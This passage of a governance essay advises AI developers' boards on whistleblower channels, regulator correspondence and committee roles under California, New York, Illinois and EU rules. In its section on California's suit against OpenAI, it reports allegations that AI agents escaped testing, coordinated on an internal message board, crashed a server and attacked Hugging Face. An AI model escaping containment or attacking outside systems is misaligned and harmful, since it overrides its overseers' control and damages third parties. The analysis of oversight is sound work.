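Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, that early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025, limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. Winshell also concludes that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe.

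The first complaint is correct, but the second confuses two provisions. The definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which employees are covered, requires actual harm. Section 1107.1(a), which determines what those employees may report, covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and any violation of SB 53.

Even so, the threshold is high: the Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that the deaths must come from a single incident. It also criticizes the law for excluding contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. Ganz and Koch add in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute, so a nondisclosure agreement could stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the developer's board.

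Scott Wiener told the Public Press that he thought employees were protected before or after harm, and that the law was a bold step because it covers practices that may be legal. The newspaper replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads already cover such practices. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit disclosures to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to limit an internal channel, where the information never leaves the company.

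The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover contractors and former employees and would set no minimum level of deaths or damage (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). It was still a proposal in August 2026, but a company can open its reporting channel to all staff, contractors and evaluators without waiting for it.

### What audit committees already do

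Companies listed in the United States have run a similar channel for two decades. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, requires their audit committees to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, and for letting employees raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | California and Illinois AI acts |
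|---|---|---|
| Companies bound | Listed companies | Covered developers, listed or private |
| Subject | Accounting, internal accounting controls, auditing | Danger from catastrophic risk, violations of the act |
| Who must set up the process | The audit committee | The company |
| What directors must receive | Left to the committee's procedures | The disclosures and responses, at least quarterly |
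| Updates to the person who reported | None required | Monthly |

A listed developer can add AI safety to its existing hotline, but it can't simply reuse the format of its accounting reports. Lawyers commonly sort accounting complaints and give the audit committee a digest, with the serious ones in full. Under the AI acts, a digest alone doesn't satisfy the duty to inform directors.

Sarbanes-Oxley has a better rule than the AI acts on who controls the process for handling employees' warnings. Under the AI acts, an executive could design the process, run it, and decide which messages count as disclosures. An AI developer's board should follow Sarbanes-Oxley instead and have a committee of directors approve the procedures and the choice of the person who runs them.

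### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest public example. The company's compliance team manages an anonymous Integrity Line, aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and ordinarily gives an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases. The team handles safety concerns separately, with subject experts, and may escalate them to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate." That discretion can supplement the quarterly rule but can't replace it.

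In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. The policy appears to let every employee use the channel, which AIWI praised. But AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though OpenAI may do all of these things in practice.

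Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Many reports of a breach will touch on the officer's own work without accusing anyone by name, so they may still go to the officer. Sending a copy to a director would reduce this problem.

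As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. Some developers listed the board or its audit committee among those overseeing the whistleblowing function when they answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

### The quarterly summary

Directors need a summary to see patterns, with the disclosures attached.

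| Item | What directors should see |
|---|---|
| Number and kind | Reports received, closed and still open, sorted into catastrophic danger, violations of the AI acts, other safety concerns and retaliation; how many were anonymous |
| Age | How long each case has been open, and the date of the last monthly update |
| Investigator | Who is investigating, and whether that person answers to anyone whose work is in question |
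| Outcome | Confirmed, not confirmed, too vague to investigate, or a disagreement about policy; any repairs, with an owner and a date |
| Retaliation | Every complaint, and every dismissal or demotion in the past year of someone known to have raised a concern |
| Attachments | Each disclosure the acts cover, with the company's responses |

The company will not know whether an anonymous reporter is a covered employee. It should therefore attach every anonymous report about catastrophic danger or a violation of the acts. For complaints about pay or office behavior, a count is enough.

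"Disagreement about policy" is a legitimate outcome, because employees can object to a decision that managers made carefully and lawfully. But it is also an easy way to close an awkward case. For each case closed this way, the summary should name the person who made the disputed decision and confirm that they knew the facts in the employee's report.

Board reports need a separate line on retaliation because directors are unlikely to hear of it otherwise. Three former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In January, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had raised child-safety concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI said the dismissal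 was unrelated to those concerns and that it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Outsiders can't tell who is right in either case, but a board can ask for the evidence. The general counsel should tell the committee chair before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. The chair would have no veto, but a lawyer who has to explain the reasons for a dismissal beforehand will notice if they are weak, and the company will need strong evidence for those reasons if the employee sues.

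### Difficult cases

#### When few people could know the fact

If four people run a biological-weapons test and an anonymous report says a manager told them to discard a failed result, that manager will have few suspects. The Institute warns that companies can probably identify many reporters, especially if only covered employees may use the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

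The quarterly rule makes this worse, since officers receive the disclosures as well as directors, and the manager may work for one of those officers. The person running the channel should ask the reporter, through the anonymous line, which details would identify them. The shared copy can then omit the date of the test and the size of the team, with a note that something is missing, while outside counsel keeps the original. The acts do not mention redaction, but they do promise anonymity, so a court would probably accept the redactions needed to protect it. The allegation itself has to stay in.

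The company should also forbid attempts to identify reporters. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) expressly did. The main text of the 2026 version says that OpenAI cannot access metadata that would identify reporters, but it does not repeat the ban. A ban is still useful because a manager who has already narrowed the possible reporters to four people has little need for metadata.

#### When the report accuses an executive or director

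The acts exempt a company from having to share a disclosure with the person it accuses, but they don't expressly prohibit sharing it, so the company's own procedure should. The procedure should also send reports about the chief executive, the general counsel or the head of compliance straight to outside counsel and the committee chair. If the chair is accused, another independent director should take the chair's place.

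Leaving one report out of a numbered set would reveal its existence to the director it accuses. Outside counsel can avoid this by preparing each director's papers separately and giving totals only for the reports included in them. The other directors should then discuss the report in a session without the accused director.

A report might accuse the whole board of, for example, not caring about safety. Counsel should treat this as criticism that everyone can read, unless it alleges specific wrongdoing by particular directors. If it alleges such wrongdoing by every director, counsel should remind the reporter that the Attorney General's hotline is available.

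#### When there are no reports

If employees make no reports in a quarter, directors should still get a page stating that the number was zero. Otherwise, someone reading the minutes cannot tell whether there were no reports or the company forgot to update the board.

A count of zero reports may mean that nothing is wrong, that staff don't know about the channel, or that they don't trust it. The page should therefore show how many people can use the channel, when the company last gave employees the required notice of their rights, and whether a test message got through. After two or three quarters without a report, the committee could commission an anonymous staff survey. AIWI also suggests measuring reporters' satisfaction, but that is possible only if someone has made a report.

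#### When employees go straight to the authorities

Covered employees may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority without telling the company first. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns that Justice Department incentives encourage people to report quickly outside the company. Ganz and Koch note that the EU's AI Office has opened its own reporting channel.

Many employees will still raise concerns internally first. AIWI reports that 75% of successful Securities and Exchange Commission whistleblowers in 2021 had done so, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had first reported internally. Employees who know the retaliation figure have a good reason to skip the company's channel.

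A company may learn that an employee has warned an outside authority only when an official asks about it. Managers should then investigate the substance of the warning and add it to the quarterly summary, without trying to identify the source. From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals of covered employees' reports. Because few companies are covered, directors should compare those totals with the company's own. If the state received several warnings in a year when the company's channel received none, the warnings may have come from another developer's staff. The committee should still find out whether the company's employees trust the channel.

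## Which dealings with regulators belong before the board?

A regulator's letter that reveals an employee's warning deserves directors' attention, but most letters are less important, and many only confirm receipt. The state AI acts don't require managers to show directors any of them, so each board needs its own rule for which letters it reads in full, which it gets in summary and which are only reported as a total.

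### Who writes to a developer in the United States

In each state an agency receives most of the filings, and the Attorney General can sue.

| Authority | What the company sends | What may come back |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries | Questions about a filing, or about an incident that a member of the public reported |
| California Attorney General | Nothing routine | Inquiries, subpoenas, a suit |
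| New York Department of Financial Services, through its new AI office | Incident reports, disclosure statements | Questions, daily fines, new rules |
| New York Attorney General | Nothing routine | Inquiries, subpoenas, a suit |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Incident reports, disclosure statements, risk summaries, audit reports | Questions, daily fines |
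| Illinois Attorney General | Incident reports, audit reports | Inquiries, subpoenas, a suit |

If managers show directors only the correspondence that cites an AI act, the board could miss demands, lawsuits and investigations by other authorities. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says a coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Boone reported that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm they say its chatbot did to users. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

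#### Disclosure statements

A covered developer already operating in New York needs its disclosure statement ready by January 1, 2027, because it can't lawfully keep operating there without one. Directors should see the first statement as filed. Renewals can go into the quarterly count, unless the company's ownership has changed.

A regulator will probably write first to the contact person named in the statement. If that person left the company in March, a letter sent in April might go unanswered until its deadline has passed. The company should also give a shared legal mailbox, if the form allows it, and check every quarter that the named person still works there.

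### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs it. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances, missed warnings, removed safeguards from models it was testing, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

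The suit rests on two older laws, neither of which depends on the definitions in SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, the state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published a separate and narrower document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. As with Anthropic's scaling policy, a promise made outside the SB 53 framework can still be evidence that a company misled the public.

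Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000. But judges can also count misleading messages as violations, which can quickly raise the total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Shareholders could bring a derivative suit to try to recover a loss of that size from directors.

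#### What directors could have seen first

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, collected many of the dates below from the company's own statements. The last column is a proposal.

| 2026 | Event | Paper for directors |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents use an internal message board, which staff notice later in the month | A note on the finding |
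| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" | The advice and the reasons for it |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes the evaluations | The decision to resume |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face | The announcement, and a list of authorities told |
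| September | Bonta announces a formal investigation | The announcement, and a plan for answering |
| September 30 | Bonta serves a subpoena | The subpoena, and what managers propose to withhold |
| October and November | The state finds the answers inadequate | Any objection from the state, in full |

The last four rows cover dealings with the public and the authorities, and a board could have received those papers even if nobody had told it anything in May or June. The subpoena was hardly a surprise, because California Attorney General Bonta described it as part of an investigation he had already announced (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

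Six days after suing, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In an oversight suit, the June 27 alert would count as a red flag only if it reached the board. If it did not, a shareholder would more likely argue that the board had no system for hearing about such alerts. The directors certainly know about Bonta's complaint, though, and if they do nothing and a similar incident follows, they will find the complaint hard to explain away.

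### What a developer sends the EU AI Office

In US states, a developer mostly reports events and publishes its safety documents. In Europe, a company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also gives the AI Office its main safety documents, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The Code sets a deadline for each document, and the AI Act sets one for the notice that starts the process.

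| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the computing threshold, or will | Two weeks |
| Safety and Security Framework | Confirmed within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model's release; sent within five business days of confirmation |
| Updated framework | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Model report | By the day the company puts the model on the EU market |
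| Updated model report | Five business days after the company confirms the update |

The notice is due two weeks after the company knows that a model will reach the threshold, which may be when it plans the training run. The legal team therefore needs to hear about large training runs before they start.

A model report describes the model, the risks the company looked for, its tests and safeguards, and its reasons for going ahead. It must include reports from outside evaluators where these exist. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one at once and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, a signatory updates the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

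Directors should receive each model report when the AI Office does. They will have seen the statement of compliance before the release, so they need only a short note of any differences between it and the report. If managers told directors that a safeguard was untested but told the AI Office it was adequate, somebody should explain the discrepancy before an official finds it. The company can handle a routine framework update like other changes to the framework.

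#### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under Article 55, a provider that hasn't signed the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act, and the Commission assesses those means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's, item by item. The board should see that comparison at least once a year, since it has no list of Code commitments to check managers' work against. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, so the board should expect a longer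 correspondence log.

### What the AI Office can demand

Four articles of the Act matter most to directors:

- **Article 91** lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong answer.
- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, if the information it has is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
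- **Article 93** lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 101** provides for fines.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for breaching its safety duties, ignoring a request, refusing access or failing to carry out a measure. It can also fine a company, up to the same maximum, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model was safe. The company remains responsible for mistakes in answers sent by its outside lawyers. An answer to an Article 91 request therefore needs the same checking as a securities filing, and a named executive should confirm its facts.

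The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after the powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggested. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. These requests concerned the summer's break-ins and may have been among those sent in August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews article, adds that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

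Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which began in internal tests. A company that doubts the Office's authority can still answer, stating in writing that it does not accept the Office's jurisdiction. If it refuses to answer and turns out to be wrong about jurisdiction, it could be fined, so managers should tell directors before refusing.

The Office is so far known only to have asked questions, but officials have mentioned stronger measures. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people when its powers began. With so few people to test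 models, the Office will probably rely heavily on written answers, so their accuracy will matter more.

The Office does not depend only on what companies tell it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Office has opened a complaint form for the public, another for businesses that build on a provider's model, and a confidential channel for people who work with providers. It also reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, though he may not have known of a confidential report.

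### A correspondence log

The general counsel's office should record every contact with a regulator, including calls and meetings, in one log. Each entry needs the date, the authority, the legal basis, the deadline, the person answering, the date of the answer, and any promise the company made. It should also have one of three levels, which determines what directors see.

| Level | Contacts | What directors get |
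|---|---|---|
| Full text | Subpoenas, suits and formal requests for information; requests for access to a model; any letter that suggests a violation, opens an inquiry, proposes a penalty or a restriction, or finds an earlier answer inadequate | The document, to the committee chair within 24 hours and to all directors within three business days |
| Summary | Technical questions about a filing, informal meetings, agreed extensions, inspections that found nothing | A paragraph each, every quarter |
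| Count only | Filings made on time, receipts, changes of address | The number made and the number due, every quarter |

At the first level, directors read a document if it could lead to a penalty, an order or a lawsuit, or if a regulator disputes something the company has told it. The second level covers contacts that required judgment but carried no threat. The third covers matters a clerk could have handled with a checklist.

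A company can't wait three business days if an authority orders it to act sooner. In that case, the general counsel should call the chair and send the text of the order the same day.

The rule will sometimes be hard to apply. An email from the Office of Emergency Services asking for the date of an incident is a technical question. A follow-up asking why that date differs from the one in a news article suggests that the state doubts the company's account, so it belongs at the first level even if it is polite. When in doubt, the general counsel should choose the higher level, and should move a whole exchange up if a regulator asks about the same subject three times.

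The team whose work is in question should not choose the level, because it will tend to see a worrying letter as a misunderstanding. Any director should be able to ask for the full text of any entry. Twice a year, the committee chair could read ten random entries from the lower levels, which would take about an hour and show whether managers are sorting letters honestly.

The number of first-level documents should be small enough for directors to read them all, though some general counsel will object that directors don't have time to read subpoenas. A subpoena with 60 numbered demands is tedious, but no director needs to check each demand. If a board receives a first-level document every week, the company probably has a serious problem with a regulator, and the directors should be spending time on it.

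#### Missed deadlines

Every missed deadline should appear in the quarterly papers, however short the delay and whether or not the regulator noticed. The state acts make no general exception for short delays, so a filing two days late could be a violation. If the late document was an incident report, or the regulator has complained, the chair should hear about it within 24 hours.

When the company misses a regulator's deadline, the report to the board should state why, who noticed, and whether it has happened before. An extension counts only if the regulator agreed to it in writing. Without this rule, managers might record a late answer as on time because an official seemed unconcerned on the phone.

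Companies can also miss a deadline without realizing it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office that requires 21 days' written notice before certain changes, such as a change of control. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, and one that lacks required information doesn't count as filed. A company that sent an incomplete notice 25 days ahead might find three weeks later that the 21 days had never started.

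#### Promises to regulators

The same agreement shows why a log needs a list of promises. In return for the Attorney General's not objecting to the restructuring, OpenAI undertook, among other things:

- to give advance notice of any material change to the powers of its Safety and Security Committee
- to make senior people available to the Attorney General's office every quarter
- to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year
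- to have at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who serves only on the nonprofit's board, within a year

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains a similar promise about directors and another about advance notice of significant governance changes. In September 2026, about a month before the one-year period ended, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named the additional director.

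A promise like that is easy to lose track of because the lawyers who negotiated it move on to other work, so the list should give each promise an owner, a due date and the evidence that the company has kept it. It should include promises that executives made aloud in meetings, since the official who heard them may have the only written record. Directors should see the whole list once a year and anything overdue every quarter. Managers need the board's help to keep promises that concern the board itself, such as the one about directors.

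Some voluntary promises become binding. During talks with the Commission under Article 93, a provider can offer to take measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. That can be good for the company, but directors should approve the offer before managers make it, since it may restrict a product for years. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and other developers accepted a nonbinding White House safety framework with commitments on internal oversight and independent audits. Duball reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said developers would have to make the commitments more specific. A company that does so should add the specific version to its list, because a state could cite a broken public commitment as evidence of deception.

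### Why directors need the regulator's own words

Managers can describe a dispute with a regulator accurately and still leave directors with the wrong idea. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. Bonta had alleged that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Both sides may be sincere, since lawyers often negotiate a subpoena's scope and can regard a partial answer as cooperation. But a director who had heard only the company's description would not have expected a lawsuit.

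The European requests could cause a similar misunderstanding. A manager could truthfully tell directors that the company had volunteered documents to the AI Office and was now answering further questions. The important fact is that the Office found the documents insufficient, and a busy manager might omit it without meaning to mislead anyone.

Blue Bell's directors heard only the good news about sanitation. A regulator's letter is one of the few documents about a company's compliance that managers did not write, and a rule that it go to directors unedited gives managers one less chance to soften it.

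Regulators can be wrong, some write partly for the press, and a complaint gives only one side's argument. Managers should therefore attach a cover note of no more than a page, with their response and the evidence for it, so that directors can judge for themselves. The note should quote the regulator's most serious criticism exactly, so that a director who reads only the note still sees it.

Directors take a risk by reading a regulator's letter in full, because it can then become a red flag, just as an audit report can. But a summary offers them little protection, because a court would ask why the board had arranged to see only the favorable version.

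### Rules that are still pending

Directors need to know only about AI rules that could change the company's obligations within about two years, because a model that starts training now may still be in use then. A one-page quarterly list would be enough, giving each proposal's stage, its likely start date, what the company would have to change, and what the company's lobbyists are saying about it. The last item lets directors notice if the company is privately opposing a rule it publicly supports.

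California's proposals of November 18, 2026, belong at the top of that list. Besides baseline standards and independent testing, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Governor Newsom presented these as recommendations, and most would need new legislation. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any bill.

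Even before there is a bill giving the state power to order a model shut down, directors could usefully ask managers whether the company could do so within an hour, including the copies that customers run on other companies' servers. They could also ask who would give the instruction outside working hours. If managers don't know the answers, the company would have a safety problem even without a new law. A company that has released a model's weights to the public can't recall them.

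A cap on recursive self-improvement could affect the company's research more than any existing rule, because developers already use AI for a growing share of their work on new models. Managers should give directors an estimate of how much of that work a cap would cover, though nobody can be precise until legislators define "recursive self-improvement".

Two less visible changes could come sooner. Once New York's act takes effect, the state's new office can write its own reporting rules. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. If legislators lowered the computing threshold, a company that had never filed anything in California could become a covered developer without changing its business.

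## Which committee should own each subject?

A framework change, an incident note, an employee's warning and a regulator's letter can all concern the same model, so directors need to agree in advance who reads them. The courts faulted the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing for having no committee responsible for safety, but Delaware law lets boards choose their own committee structure. An AI developer can use its audit committee, create a safety committee, or keep the subject with the full board.

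### The audit committee

At a company listed in the United States, every audit committee member must be independent of management, and the committee can hire lawyers and experts at the company's expense. It already hires the financial auditor and oversees a hotline for accounting complaints. At most companies it also receives reports from internal audit, the staff who check the company's own controls. The AI acts impose deadlines, signed statements and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, which are all familiar to people who supervise financial reporting. Regular briefings to an audit committee also helped Marriott's directors win their case.

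The main difficulty with giving AI safety to the audit committee is time. Boeing's reformed safety committee met roughly nine times a year on safety alone. An audit committee that already meets eight times a year would have to roughly double its meetings to match that. It would more likely give AI safety the last half hour of a meeting about quarterly results, much as Boeing's audit committee concentrated on financial risk before the crashes.

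Audit committee members have to understand financial statements, but no rule requires them to understand a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They would probably notice a late compliance statement but might miss that it relied on a test that was too easy.

### A dedicated safety committee

A safety committee has more time, and the board can recruit members for it who know how developers test models. It also has the best precedent, Boeing's reformed committee.

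No stock exchange rule requires a safety committee to be independent or gives it a budget for advisers, so its charter has to do both. Qualified independent directors may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or depend on one for research funding. The board has to ask about those ties before it calls a director independent.

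A committee of AI experts may also be more interested in the science than in the filings. It could spend two hours on whether a model can deceive its evaluators and never ask whether the company sent California its summary of the risks from using its models internally. The board's oversight duty applies most clearly to the filings, so the committee needs at least one member who will track deadlines.

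### The full board

*Marchand* leaves room for the whole board to do this work, which may be the most sensible choice for a small board. If two of five directors are founders, a committee of independent directors would be the other three, who would then have to repeat everything to the founders. The whole board should see employees' disclosures and vote on important framework changes in any case.

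When the full board owns a subject, the managers under scrutiny are often in the room. Anthropic's chief executive is a director and its president chairs the board. A director can hardly ask the head of safety, in front of the chief executive, whether the chief executive overruled a test result. A board that meets four times a year also has to deal with strategy, financing and pay, and a subject shared among nine directors may get no one's full attention.

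Most covered developers can support a safety committee, and it should lead on most subjects. The audit committee should take the subjects that require checking whether managers are being honest, chiefly the outside audit and the channel employees use to report concerns. The full board should vote on the largest changes and hear from the safety committee's chair at every meeting. A board of five or six directors can do all of this without committees, provided that the independent directors also meet alone.

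### The EU Code's four roles

The European Commission asks each company that has signed its Code of Practice to assign four roles (safety chapter, Commitment 8).

| Role | Work | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces serious risks from its models | A specific committee of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
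| Ownership | Managing those risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risk | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the directors or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, a sub-committee or a similar party, with outside help as appropriate |

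A company that assigns the roles this way, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have complied with this part of the Code. It can choose a different arrangement if that suits its structure, but it loses the presumption. The Code lets smaller companies give oversight to a single director, but few covered developers would be small enough.

Oversight and assurance divide well between the two committees. The safety committee can oversee the safety arrangements, while internal audit reports to the audit committee on whether they work. If one committee did both, it would receive reports on its own performance.

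The Code is looser than Delaware law in one respect, since the "suitable independent body" does not have to consist of directors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared developers' published arrangements and found that Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, to review and approve response plans. Such a council might satisfy the Code if it is independent enough. But a shareholder suing in Delaware would ask what reached the directors, and a council that never reported to them would not help their defense, just as Blue Bell's sanitation manuals did not. A company with such a council should require it to report to a committee of directors every quarter.

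Under Measure 8.2, the company's leadership must also oversee the resources of everyone who holds one of the four roles, including staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but safety tests run on the same chips that train models and serve paying customers, so a well-funded safety team can still wait weeks to run a test. Each quarter, directors could ask how much computing power the safety team requested and how much it received.

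For many developers, these assignments will also be binding in California, because the Code requires a company's framework to describe them and the same document can serve as its framework under SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws on both sets of rules and has a chapter on responsibility that follows Commitment 8. A company breaks its own framework if the document names a committee to oversee catastrophic risk and that committee doesn't do the work.

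### What developers have set up

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is unusual because its safety committee belongs to a different corporation from the one that makes the models. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the company's 2025 restructuring, the California Attorney General's Office and the Delaware Department of Justice secured conditions that included these:

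- The Safety and Security Committee stays in the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the safety information its directors receive.
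- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The company has its own Audit & Risk Committee, made up entirely of independent directors.

The committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and gives the committee some credit for it, but found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. If it has none, its members, who are part-time directors, may not learn of a reason to halt a release.

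Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Tech Policy Press that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which appears to fulfill its promise of a second director who serves only the nonprofit. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Christiano is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

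The structure raises a question of Delaware law that no court has answered. The company's directors owe their oversight duty to the company, so a shareholder could argue that a committee of the nonprofit is not their reporting system. The directors could reply that the committee has contractual authority over the company and that most of them sit on both boards. That would be a good answer if the committee's findings regularly reached the company's board and the board's minutes recorded them. Kolter attends as an observer, so his knowledge does not count as a company director's. The committee should therefore have a standing place on the company board's agenda. Employees' disclosures under SB 53 should also go to the company's own directors, because that law's duty falls on the developer.

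The Safety and Security Committee's powers come from a written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on September 15, 2024, a year before California enacted SB 53, so the consent can't name any of the state acts. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it and to explain how far "safety and security" extends. That uncertainty could affect even ordinary compliance. If OpenAI sent an incident report late, the Safety and Security Committee might consider it a filing problem and leave it to the Audit & Risk Committee, which might consider it a safety problem and leave it to the Safety and Security Committee.

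#### Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, and trading began on November 19. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the filing describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. That description names no statute. A charter for this committee should name the right company document as well as the laws. A committee responsible only for the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would not oversee the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the Attorney General can enforce.

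Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets more attention than the committee, but it does a different job. Its special class of shares elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven seats by Stokel-Walker's count. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

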